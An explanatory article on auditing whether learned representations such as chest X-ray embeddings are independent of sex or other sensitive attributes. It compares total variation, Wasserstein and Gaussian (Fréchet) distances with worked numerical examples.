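# Measuring whether a learned representation is independent of sensitive attributes with Wasserstein and Gaussian distances

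## What it means for a representation to be independent of a sensitive attribute

In machine learning, a representation is a vector of numbers that one model, the encoder, computes from a person's data and passes on to other models. These vectors often contain information about a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect how a person is treated. A representation is independent of sex if its vectors have the same distribution among women as among men. In that case, no later model that uses only the vectors can favour one sex on average. Encoders seldom achieve this, so researchers want to measure how far a representation is from independence. They can use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's vectors would have to move to match the other's, or a simpler Gaussian distance, which compares only the means and covariances of the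 two groups.

### One set of vectors, many users

If several outside groups want to use a hospital's archive of chest X-rays, the hospital can run each image once through a large pretrained model and share only the resulting vectors, called embeddings or representations. The vectors take up less storage than the images and spare the recipients much of the computing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes precomputed embeddings as an increasingly attractive substitute for sharing images in multi-centre medical research.

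Z is a patient's vector and S is the sensitive attribute, here sex, with S = 0 for men and S = 1 for women. One recipient trains a small model on the vectors to detect pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. Another wants to detect a different disease or has not yet chosen one. For each task, the label Y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The recipient's model, called a downstream model, receives only Z and returns an answer Ŷ, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

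*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes the same structure in lending, where a credit bureau prepares the data, a bank uses it to decide on loans, and a government authority oversees the fair use of the data.

One encoder can supply embeddings to many downstream models. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained 200 such models on chest X-ray embeddings from three encoders. Medical images themselves also carry demographic information. Earlier audits listed in *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) found that networks can predict age and sex from photographs of the retina, and that chest X-ray models encode sex and race.

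### Independence, demographic parity and equalised odds

Z is independent of S when, for every set A of possible vectors,

P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1).

A representation is independent of a binary sensitive attribute S when its distribution among people with S = 0, P0, is the same as its distribution among people with S = 1, P1. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) built an early encoder with this aim in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*. They wanted to remove information about S from the representation once, so that any later processing could use what remained.

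Demographic parity is a property of decisions. It holds when the rate of positive answers is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

The absolute difference between the two sides is the parity gap. Independence of Z brings the gap to zero for every downstream model, and the proof takes two lines. Let A be the set of vectors to which the model answers yes. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

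The middle equality holds by independence, and the outer two follow from the definition of A. The argument assumes that the model receives only Z, but it assumes nothing about the task, the type of model or the intentions of whoever trained it. The guarantee therefore no longer applies if a recipient joins the vectors to a table of postcodes.

The guarantee also depends on the population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer, are sure to satisfy demographic parity under every possible distribution of people. Its example is an encoder built on data from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, then used at a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The change in ratio would do no harm by itself, since the parity gap compares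 rates within each group. But the applicants in each group are unlikely to resemble a random draw from that group's training data. A branch in a wealthy district attracts different applicants from both groups, and the two shifts need not match.

Equalised odds brings in the label. It requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

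A model that finds every pneumothorax and raises no false alarms satisfies equalised odds in any patient population, but it violates demographic parity if the condition is more common in one sex (that is, if the base rates differ). Independence of Z therefore does not guarantee equalised odds, and the two aims conflict when base rates are unequal. Addressing this requires computing distances within each label. Published figures for violations of equalised odds also use different scales. Lechner and colleagues average the gaps in the two error rates, while Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, add them, so the same classifier can score 0.1 on one scale and 0.2 on the other.

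### Why measure the vectors when decisions are what matter

A model's decisions affect people, so the obvious audit is to compare each model's decision rates across groups. With one model and one task, that is probably better than auditing the representation. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company whose leadership wants many teams to build on the same user data. Checking every team's model can become too complex and expensive, and some of the models do not exist yet. If one team cleans the data first, the leadership can examine the resulting representation once.

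Testing a representation on one known task is a poor substitute for examining the representation itself. Pouget and colleagues point out that an encoder scored on one task could discard everything except its yes/no prediction for that task without lowering its score. When they re-tested prominent methods on tasks the encoders had not seen in training, some supposedly fair representations led to more unfair decisions than models trained with no fairness constraint.

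Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider criteria that compare the average of some function between two groups, such as demographic parity for a given classifier. They prove that if the groups' distributions differ at all, then for any finite list of such criteria that the groups pass, there is another that they fail. If the distributions are equal, the groups pass every criterion of this kind.

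A measurement on Z describes the worst case, so a large distance between the groups shows what a downstream model could do, not what a particular model does. Madras and colleagues consider a data owner who sells representations to vendors. An indifferent vendor cares only about accuracy, while an adversarial vendor tries to discriminate. The indifferent vendor's parity gap cannot exceed the largest gap the adversarial vendor could achieve, so protecting against the adversarial vendor also protects against the indifferent one. However, a vector may clearly encode sex even though a particular disease model doesn't use that information. The audits in *Shortcut or Overlap?* did not test whether disease predictions rely on the demographic signal.

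### Total variation distance is the worst parity gap

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

TV(P0, P1) = max over A of |P0(A) − P1(A)|.

TV is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they do not overlap. Each yes/no rule on Z corresponds to the set A of vectors that get a yes, and its parity gap is |P0(A) − P1(A)|. TV is the maximum of this quantity over all sets A, so it is the largest parity gap that any yes/no rule on Z can produce. When the distributions have densities p0 and p1, the worst rule gives a yes wherever p1(z) is greater than p0(z). Leaving out any such region, or adding one where p0 is greater, shrinks the gap. A rule that answers at random for some vectors cannot produce a larger gap, because its gap is an average over rules that do not answer at random.

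Luo, Wang and colleagues call an encoder ε-fair if the parity gap is at most ε for every downstream model and every task (*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, 2025). By the argument above, this is equivalent to TV ≤ ε. For models that output scores, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives the matching inequality, in which the total variation distance between the two groups' predictions is at most that between their representations.

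The same quantity governs how well anyone can guess S from Z. A probe is a classifier h trained to do just that. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy in group 0 and its accuracy in group 1, which rearranges to

½ P(h = 0 | S = 0) + ½ P(h = 1 | S = 1) = ½ [1 + P(h = 1 | S = 1) − P(h = 1 | S = 0)].

The difference inside the bracket is the parity gap that would result from using h to make decisions. Its largest value is TV, so the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. McNamara and colleagues state the equivalent result that the largest parity gap equals 1 minus twice the lowest balanced error rate. Madras and colleagues used the result to train an encoder against an adversary, a second network that tries to tell the groups apart. They prove that the adversary's best score bounds every classifier's parity gap, because the adversary can copy or reverse any classifier's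 answers and so score at least that classifier's gap. In statistics, the equivalent fact is that total variation determines the lowest error in deciding which of two equally likely distributions produced an observation (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026, *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*).

Unlike balanced accuracy, plain accuracy can hide a representation's dependence on a sensitive attribute when the groups differ in size. Madras and colleagues report that a probe predicted patients' age group from their fairest representation with an accuracy of 0.761, only about two points above the 0.74 or so from a constant guess. With a 74/26 split, a probe with this accuracy could have a parity gap of 0.08 or 0.68. Distinguishing these cases requires the separate accuracies for the two groups.

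A weak probe can also make a representation look more independent than it is, because the formula concerns the best probe. LEACE, which He and colleagues discuss, edits embeddings until both groups have the same mean. On the data used for the edit, a fitted linear probe then performs at chance by construction, but a nonlinear probe may still recover the attribute. For example, suppose Z is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, with standard deviation 1 in one and 2 in the other. A logistic regression fitted to the two populations gives everyone the same score, yet the rule "yes if z is further than 1.36 from zero" produces a parity gap of 0.32. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* reports from its own experiments that judging representations by a probe can make unfair ones appear fair. McNamara and colleagues also worry that a data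 user interested only in accuracy may prefer a weak learner that makes the representation look fair.

### A running example

Suppose that the representation is a single number. In group 0 it follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and in group 1 it follows N(0.5, 1). The two density curves cross halfway between the means, at 0.25, and to the right of that point group 1 has the higher density. The worst rule is therefore "yes if z > 0.25". With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1),

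TV = Φ(0.25) − Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.197.

The rule gives a yes to 40.1% of group 0 and 59.9% of group 1. No probe, however elaborate, can exceed a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.197)/2, or about 0.599. Other thresholds give smaller gaps:

| Answer yes if z is above | Yes rate, group 0 | Yes rate, group 1 | Parity gap | Group 0's rate ÷ group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.841 | 0.933 | 0.092 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.67 |
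| 1 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.34 |

The last column shows that a small parity gap can come with a low ratio between the groups' rates. This matters because some regulators compare groups by ratio, as in the 80 percent rule that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates. At a threshold of 2 the parity gap is slight, yet group 0 gets a yes only about a third as often as group 1, and the ratio falls further as the threshold rises. Total variation bounds only the difference between rates, and McNamara and colleagues point out that, in general, a high error rate for the best probe does not guarantee a good ratio.

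### Why total variation is hard to estimate

The figure of 0.197 came from known distributions, but a hospital has only a sample of patients. The natural estimate treats the two samples as if they were the distributions, and it fails. If we draw 1,000 values from each group of the running example, almost surely no two of the 2,000 values coincide. The list of the 1,000 values from group 1 then contains all of the group 1 sample and none of the group 0 sample, so the estimate is 1. It would also be 1 if the groups had identical distributions, even with a million patients. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) makes the same observation, on a scale where the maximum is 2. The estimate fails because it allows the rule "yes if this patient is on the list", which is a legitimate yes/no rule but is useless for new patients.

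Sorting the values into cells and comparing the shares in each cell works well for one number but not for vectors with many dimensions. Estimating the distance between two distributions on k cells takes a sample of the order of k/ln k, a result that *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (2014) credits to Valiant and Valiant. Splitting each coordinate of a 100-dimensional vector into just two halves gives about 10^30 cells. A better estimator cannot solve the problem for all distributions. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) quotes a theorem of Devroye and Györfi that for any method of estimating a distribution from a sample, there is some distribution for which the error on some event stays above 1/4 at every sample size. Measuring independence in many dimensions therefore requires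 assumptions about the distributions or a smaller set of rules.

A probe searches only the rules that its architecture can express, so its balanced accuracy on new patients gives a lower bound on TV, up to sampling error. The patients must be new because an encoder may hide S in its training data but not in other data. Luo and colleagues warn that estimates of the worst parity gap from the training data can therefore be too low. Their method trains an adversary on one part of the data, measures its parity gap on another part and puts a confidence interval around the result. The guarantee still assumes the best possible adversary, which training can only approximate.

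Sriperumbudur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that total variation takes its maximum over a set of functions that is too large for the distance to be estimated reliably from a sample. They propose distances that use smaller sets. One is the Wasserstein distance W1, which uses only functions whose value changes gradually with z. This excludes a function that checks whether z belongs to a patient on a list.

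## The Wasserstein distance between group distributions

Total variation depends only on how much probability the two groups put in the same places, while the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the places are. If a man's vector and a woman's vector differ only in the sixth decimal place, total variation counts them as entirely separate points. W1 and W2 count them as nearly identical, because they measure how far probability must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

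### Moving one group onto the other

Suppose Z is a single number, and a hospital has three men with values 0, 1 and 3 and three women with values 1, 2 and 6. If each man is paired with a different woman and his value is moved to hers, W1 is the smallest average move that any pairing gives. Pairing them in increasing order gives moves of 1, 1 and 3, so W1 is their average, 1.67. No other pairing has a lower average, because the women's values add up to 5 more than the men's, so the moves must total at least 5.

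W2 is the smallest root mean square move that any pairing achieves, which here is √(11/3), or 1.91. Another pairing sends 0 to 2, leaves 1 where it is and sends 3 to 6. Its average move is also 1.67, but its root mean square is 2.08 because squaring gives long moves more weight.

Real groups usually differ in size, and a continuous distribution has no list of people to pair. The general definition therefore allows a plan to split probability and send parts of it to different places. Mathematicians call such a plan a coupling. It is a joint distribution of a pair (Z0, Z1) in which Z0 has distribution P0 and Z1 has distribution P1. With E for the average and ‖·‖ for straight-line length,

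W1(P0, P1) = min E‖Z0 − Z1‖,

W2(P0, P1) = min (E‖Z0 − Z1‖²)^½,

where each minimum runs over all couplings. W1 never exceeds W2, since an average never exceeds the corresponding root mean square.

### In one dimension the distance compares quantiles

When Z is a single number, a cheapest plan keeps everyone in order: the lowest tenth of one group goes to the lowest tenth of the other, and so on up. Let Q0(u) be the value below which a fraction u of group 0 falls, and Q1(u) the same for group 1. Then

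W1 = ∫ |Q0(u) − Q1(u)| du and W2 = (∫ |Q0(u) − Q1(u)|² du)^½, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the running example, group 0 follows N(0, 1) and group 1 follows N(0.5, 1). Every quantile of group 1 is 0.5 above the matching quantile of group 0, so W1 = W2 = 0.5.

W1 and W2 differ when the group distributions have different shapes. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, each quantile of the wider group is twice the matching quantile of the narrower one, so the gap at u is |Q0(u)|. The gap's average is 0.80 and its root mean square is 1, so W1 = 0.80 and W2 = 1.

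W1 can also be written in terms of thresholds. If F0(t) and F1(t) are the shares of groups 0 and 1 with z at or below t, then W1 = ∫ |F0(t) − F1(t)| dt. The quantity inside the integral is the parity gap of the rule "yes if z > t", so W1 is the area under the curve of parity gaps plotted against t. For the running example, whose gaps at several thresholds were tabulated earlier, this area is 0.5.

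### The dual form of W1

W1 also equals a largest difference in group means:

W1(P0, P1) = max { E[f(Z) | S = 1] − E[f(Z) | S = 0] },

where the maximum runs over all functions f with slope at most 1, meaning that |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖z − z′‖ for every two vectors. Mathematicians call these functions 1-Lipschitz.

For any coupling, the difference in the group means of f is the average of f(Z1) − f(Z0), and the slope condition keeps that at or below the average of ‖Z0 − Z1‖. The largest difference in means over all f that satisfy the slope condition is therefore at most the smallest average distance over all couplings. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that the two are equal.

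This gives a way to check a value of W1. The average distance moved under any plan is an upper bound, and the difference between the group means of any function with slope at most 1 is a lower bound. In the running example, moving everyone up by 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.5, and the function f(z) = z has group means 0 and 0.5, so W1 is 0.5. For the groups with standard deviations 1 and 2, f(z) = |z| has means of 0.80 and 1.60, and their difference confirms the W1 value of 0.80.

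Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, compare this form with that of total variation. If we drop the slope condition and require only that f stay between 0 and 1, the same maximum gives total variation. A yes/no rule jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so it satisfies total variation's condition but not W1's. This is why a small W1 does not by itself limit the parity gap of every yes/no rule.

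### Equal groups and groups that do not overlap

W1 and W2 are zero exactly when the group distributions P0 and P1 are equal, because transporting one to the other requires moving mass only if they differ. The difference in means can be zero even when the distributions differ, as the example with standard deviations 1 and 2 shows.

The Wasserstein distance stays finite and still reflects how far apart the groups are when their distributions do not overlap. If an encoder gives every man the value 0 and every woman the value c, total variation is 1 whether c is 0.001 or 1,000, while W1 and W2 equal c. Miroshnikov and colleagues, at the lender Discover Financial Services, require a measure of bias to behave this way. If everyone in one group earns the same income and everyone in the other earns slightly more, the measure should shrink to zero as the two incomes converge.

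The property matters in practice because samples rarely overlap. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) give this as a reason for choosing the distance in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. In the running example, the samples of 1,000 people per group that gave a total variation estimate of 1 would give a W1 estimate close to the true value of 0.5.

A small W1 does not guarantee that a decision rule based on z will treat the groups similarly. With c = 0.001, W1 is tiny, but the rule "yes if z > 0.0005" accepts every woman and rejects every man.

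### The distance depends on the units of Z

Multiplying Z by a positive number a multiplies W1 and W2 by a but leaves every achievable parity gap unchanged. If every value in the running example is multiplied by 10, group 0 has mean 0, group 1 has mean 5, and both have standard deviation 10. The quantiles are then 5 apart, so W1 = W2 = 5. The worst rule becomes "yes if z > 2.5", which still accepts 40.1% of group 0 and 59.9% of group 1. Every other rule on the old values also has an exact counterpart on the new ones, so the achievable parity gaps are the same and total variation is still 0.197.

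The distance can also stay constant while parity gaps change. If the means stay at 0 and 0.5 and both groups have standard deviation σ, both distances equal 0.5 for every σ. Total variation, however, falls from 0.988 when σ is 0.1 to 0.197 when σ is 1 and 0.040 when σ is 5. In *Cross-Fusion Distance*, Zhang, Zhang and Song (2026) found both effects in simulations with 32 and 128 dimensions. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points grew as they rescaled the whole space. It stayed nearly constant as they widened the clouds around fixed centres, even though the clouds overlapped more.

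They also found that a few extreme points raised the distance sharply. For example, if the groups are identical except that 1% of one group is 100 units away, W1 is about 1 and W2 is nearly 10, although no rule can produce a parity gap above 0.01.

When a representation has several coordinates, those with the largest scale dominate the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the first coordinate has standard deviation 100 and a group difference in means of 2, while the second has standard deviation 1 and a difference of 0.5. If the groups differ only by this shift, the distance is √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06, nearly all of it from the first coordinate. But a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a parity gap of at most 0.008, while one that uses only the second can have a gap of up to 0.197.

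Miroshnikov and colleagues consider sensitivity to scale an advantage, and for some quantities it is. If a model predicts income, a distance in dollars should double when the differences between groups double. But a coordinate of a chest X-ray embedding has no meaningful unit, and a downstream model can undo any rescaling by adjusting its weights.

### What the remedies assume

The most common remedy is to put every coordinate on the same scale. *Fast distance computation of multivariate distributions via nonparanormal transport* (2026) pools the data from all the distributions, subtracts each coordinate's median and divides by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. This treats all coordinates as equally important, including any that hardly vary and carry only numerical noise. The result also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating Z before standardising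 can change the distance even though it leaves every achievable parity gap unchanged.

Dividing by the pooled standard deviation also limits the distance, because the pooled spread includes the difference between the groups. For two groups of equal size with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart, the distance after dividing is δ/√(1 + δ²/4). This is 0.485 for the running example and 1.96 when δ is 10, and it never exceeds 2.

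Dividing by the spread within the groups avoids this ceiling, and the running example then gives 0.5 in any units. But the result depends on which group's spread we use. For standard deviations of 1 and 2, W2 is 1 if we divide by the narrower group's spread and 0.5 if we divide by the wider group's. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) compares a network's activations on blurred or noisy images with its activations on clean ones, and divides by the spread on the clean images. Clean images are a natural reference there, but neither group is when we compare men and women.

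Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest dividing by twice the standard deviation of the model's output over everyone. Zhang and colleagues object to normalisation in general because no choice is canonical, extreme values distort some scalings, and others make it hard to tell whether a change comes from the groups or the scaling. They instead use minus the logarithm of the share of total variance that lies within the groups. This distance has no units and equals 0.061 in the running example. It is zero whenever the group means match, which they intend because they regard differences in shape as meaningful structure, such as biological variation. This is a serious fault for an audit of independence, because the measure is zero for the groups with standard deviations 1 and 2, where a parity gap of 0.32 is possible.

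A more modest option is to keep the original units and compare only distances computed with the same encoder, layer and data preparation. An auditor could then say that the distance between the sexes is larger at one hospital than at another. This assumes that the scale means the same thing at both hospitals, and it rules out comparing two encoders, or one encoder before and after retraining. The layer has to stay fixed because distances differ between layers. Schneider and colleagues found that the largest shifts in ResNet-50, an image classifier, were in early and late layers that reduce the image's resolution.

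For model outputs, *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) divides a predictor's distance by that of the most accurate predictor without a fairness constraint. A result of 0.25 means that a quarter of the original disparity remains. The units cancel if both models predict the same quantity, such as wages, but the ratio doesn't show how large the original disparity was.

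The scale problem also makes the distance hard to combine with other measures. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) builds an index of how strongly fairness metrics contradict one another and tests it on face-recognition scores. It defines a Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores but leaves it out of the index "due to differences in scale and interpretation". The index therefore covers only error rates and accuracy, and the study does not show whether a Wasserstein score would have agreed with them. Alsayed also formed the groups from the first letters of people's names rather than from demographic attributes.

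### How the distance came into fairness research

The idea goes back at least to 2012, when Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that if a transport-like distance between two groups is small, classifiers that treat similar people similarly also treat the groups similarly on average. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues proposed repairing a dataset by moving each feature's group distributions towards a common one.

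Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, applied the distance to learned representations. They train an encoder to minimise L_A + αL_D, where L_A is the error in reconstructing a person's original data from Z, L_D is an estimate of W1 between the group distributions, and α weights L_D relative to L_A. They estimate W1 from its dual form by training a second model, the critic, to act as f and maximise the difference in group means.

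They used a distance instead of a probe because of their results with two earlier adversarial methods, one of them by Madras and colleagues. On census data, the adversary ended up unable to predict the sensitive attribute, but a new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards, could usually separate the groups.

Two features of the method weaken its link to W1. First, the critic is linear, so the largest difference it can find depends only on the groups' means and would be zero for the groups with standard deviations 1 and 2. Second, the objective, as stated in the paper, doesn't fix the scale of Z. If the encoder divides Z by 10 and the decoder multiplies by 10, L_D falls to a tenth of its value, but the reconstruction error and the parity gaps stay the same.

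For the five racial categories in the census data, Feng and colleagues measured W1 between each category and everyone else. The distances ranged from 0.274 to 0.468 on the original features and from 0.001 to 0.002 on the learned representation. These distances come from different spaces with different units, so the ratio between them means little. Feng and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict high income and divided the highest average score of any category by the lowest. This ratio has no units, so it gives a more persuasive comparison. It fell from 1.70 on the original features to 1.01 on the learned representation, while the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.64 to 0.42.

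Three months later, Jiang and colleagues applied W1 to a model's output. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and answer yes above a threshold, but demographic parity at one threshold does not guarantee it at another. Jiang and colleagues therefore ask for the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, which they call strong demographic parity, and use W1 to measure how far a model is from satisfying it. By the threshold formula, W1 for these scores is the average parity gap over thresholds drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

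Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 in one group and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the yes rates are 25% and 50%, a gap of 0.25. The average gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which equals W1, is lower, at 0.1, because thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.7 produce no gap. Jiang and colleagues prove that W1 also equals the share of decisions that would change, averaged over the same thresholds, if we moved one group's scores onto the other's using the optimal transport plan. The range from 0 to 1 fixes the scale, so the unit problem does not arise here. However, the result describes only one model's output, not the representation behind it.

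### More than two groups

Researchers summarise the distances for several groups in different ways. An auditor can report the largest distance between any pair. Xu and Strohmer (2022) average the distances over pairs in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*. Feng and colleagues compare each group with everyone else, which takes five comparisons for five groups instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. Hu and colleagues take the largest W1 between any group and the whole population.

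Another approach measures the distance from each group to a barycentre, a distribution that plays the role of an average. Xu and Strohmer compare the barycentre to the mean of a set of points, except that each point is itself a distribution. Jiang and colleagues choose the distribution with the smallest average W1 distance to the groups, weighted by group size. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) measures violations of demographic parity by the W2 distance from each group's predictions to the barycentre of all the groups' predictions.

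All these summaries are zero exactly when every group has the same distribution, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose there are three groups, and Z has standard deviation 1 in each. Group A has mean 0 and 60% of the people, group B has mean −0.5 and 30%, and group C has mean 2 and 10%.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest distance between two groups | 2.50 |
| Largest distance between a group and everyone else | 2.17 |
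| Largest distance between a group and the whole population | 1.95 |
| Average distance over the three pairs | 1.67 |
| Average W1 to the barycentre, weighted by group size | 0.35 |

The group's distance from the whole population is smaller than its distance from everyone else because the population includes the group. For W1, the dual form shows that the first distance is exactly 1 − p times the second, where p is the group's share of the population. Here p = 0.1, so the distance from the whole population is 0.9 × 2.17 = 1.95. A group with 90% of the people would be only a tenth as far from the whole population as from everyone else.

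If one group holds more than half of the people, the W1 barycentre is that group's distribution, by the triangle inequality. Here that group is A, so A contributes nothing to the average and group C contributes only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Weighting by size makes sense when the aim is to change as few decisions as possible, which is why Jiang and colleagues chose it. For an audit meant to protect small groups, the largest distance between any two groups is probably the better summary.

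### Age and other continuous attributes

Age has no natural groups, and a dataset may contain at most one person of any exact age. Sorting people into age bands restores the two-group method, but the result depends on where the bands begin and end. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, compare the distribution of Z at each age s with its distribution over all ages, and average the distances:

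E_S [ D(P(Z | S), P(Z)) ].

D is an integral probability metric, meaning the largest difference between a function's means under two distributions, over a chosen set of functions. When the set is all functions with slope at most 1, D is W1.

Suppose that Z and age are jointly normal, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.4. Among people of age s, Z has mean 0.4s and standard deviation 0.92. By the quantile formula, the W2 distance between this distribution and the overall distribution of Z is 0.08 at the average age and 0.80 at two standard deviations above it. The average over ages gives little weight to the few people at the extremes, where the distance is largest.

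To estimate the distribution at age s, Kong and colleagues use everyone in the sample but give more weight to people whose age is close to s. In simulations with 100 people and a known answer, the weighted estimates came much closer to the truth than estimates from two, three or four age bands, whose bias grew with the number of bands.

In practice they replace W1 with Gaussian-kernel MMD, which has an explicit formula, because W1 would need a separate numerical maximisation for each person in the sample. They acknowledge that the functions defining MMD are very smooth, so the guarantee applies only to smooth downstream models.

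*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) instead uses the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is the W1 distance between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The same definition covers two groups, several groups or a continuous attribute. But the transport plan now moves pairs (Z, S), so the user must choose a distance between values of S and decide how it compares with distance in Z, for example how many units of Z equal one year of age.

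## The Gaussian distance, which compares only means and covariances

When the representation is a single number, sorting the two groups is enough to find the Wasserstein distance between them. Vectors with hundreds of coordinates have no natural order, so finding the optimal transport plan becomes a large optimisation problem. But if both groups are Gaussian, a formula gives W2 directly from their means and covariances. The Gaussian distance applies this formula to any two groups, whether or not they are Gaussian.

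### The formula

Let μ0 and μ1 be the mean vectors of the two groups and Σ0 and Σ1 their covariance matrices. A covariance matrix has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The Gaussian distance d satisfies

d² = ‖μ0 − μ1‖² + tr(Σ0 + Σ1 − 2(Σ0^½ Σ1 Σ0^½)^½).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and M^½ is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is M. The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second compares the groups' spread and correlations. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, derived an equivalent formula and showed that the square root of the second term is a metric on covariance matrices, so the second term is zero only when the two matrices are equal.

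With one coordinate, the matrices are just the variances σ0² and σ1², and the second term is σ0² + σ1² − 2σ0σ1, so

d² = (μ0 − μ1)² + (σ0 − σ1)².

In the running example, N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1) have equal standard deviations, so d is the difference in means, 0.5. For two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, d = 1. Both values match the W2 distances found earlier from quantiles. With several uncorrelated coordinates, d² is the sum of the coordinates' separate d² values.

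Two groups can differ in their correlations even when each coordinate has the same distribution in both. Suppose Z has two coordinates, each N(0, 1) in both groups, with correlation −0.6 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. The sum of the coordinates divided by √2 has standard deviation 0.63 in group 0 and 1.26 in group 1. For their difference divided by √2, these values are reversed. The standard deviations differ by 0.63 in each direction, so d² = 2 × 0.63² ≈ 0.8 and d ≈ 0.89. A rule that accepts cases whose coordinates have the same sign would accept 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. Treating the covariance matrices as diagonal to save computing time would give a distance of 0.

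The distance d has several names, including the Fréchet distance and, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the Gelbrich distance. Some software reports d² as the Fréchet distance. For example, PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance* omits the square root, so it returns 0.25 instead of 0.5 for the running example.

### Why the Gaussian distance never exceeds W2

W2 is the smallest root mean square move over all couplings. For any coupling of the two groups, the mean squared move expands to

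E‖Z0 − Z1‖² = ‖μ0 − μ1‖² + tr Σ0 + tr Σ1 − 2 tr Ψ,

where Ψ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of Z0 and those of Z1. The first three terms are the same for every coupling. The cheapest coupling is therefore the one with the largest tr Ψ, meaning that people high on a coordinate in one group go, as far as possible, to places high on the same coordinate in the other.

Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, showed that the largest possible value of tr Ψ for vectors with covariance matrices Σ0 and Σ1 is tr((Σ0^½ Σ1 Σ0^½)^½). In one dimension this maximum is σ0σ1, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Substituting the maximum into the expansion gives the formula for d².

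Two Gaussian groups always have a coupling that reaches the maximum, so W2 = d. For other distributions there may be no such coupling, because the joint distribution has to reproduce the full shape of both groups and not only their covariances. The cheapest coupling can then only cost more, which gives

d(P0, P1) ≤ W2(P0, P1)

for any two distributions with finite variances. The general result comes from Gelbrich (1990), in *On a Formula for the L 2 Wasserstein Metric between Measures*, and later work calls it the Gelbrich bound.

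The distances d and W2 can be equal even when neither group is Gaussian. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) extends the equality to elliptical distributions of the same type, such as two multivariate t-distributions with the same degrees of freedom. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, quote the exact condition, which is that the map that matches the means and covariances must turn one distribution into the other. With one coordinate, the groups need only have the same shape after a shift and a stretch. For example, d and W2 are both √2 for two exponential distributions with means 1 and 2.

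A large Gaussian distance therefore implies a large W2, at least when the means and covariances are exact, but when the Gaussian distance is small, W2 can be small or large. Estimating the covariances from small samples introduces its own bias.

### Two groups with the same mean and variance

Suppose Z is a single number that follows N(0, 1) in group 0 and equals −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 1. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so d = 0.

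The cheapest plan moves the lower half of group 0 to −1 and the upper half to +1. A person at z moves by the difference between |z| and 1, and the mean squared move is

E(|Z| − 1)² = 1 − 2 × 0.798 + 1 = 0.404,

where 0.798 is the average of |Z| under N(0, 1). W2 is the square root, about 0.64, which is larger than the W2 of 0.5 in the running example. The rule "yes if |z| is below 0.9" accepts 63% of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

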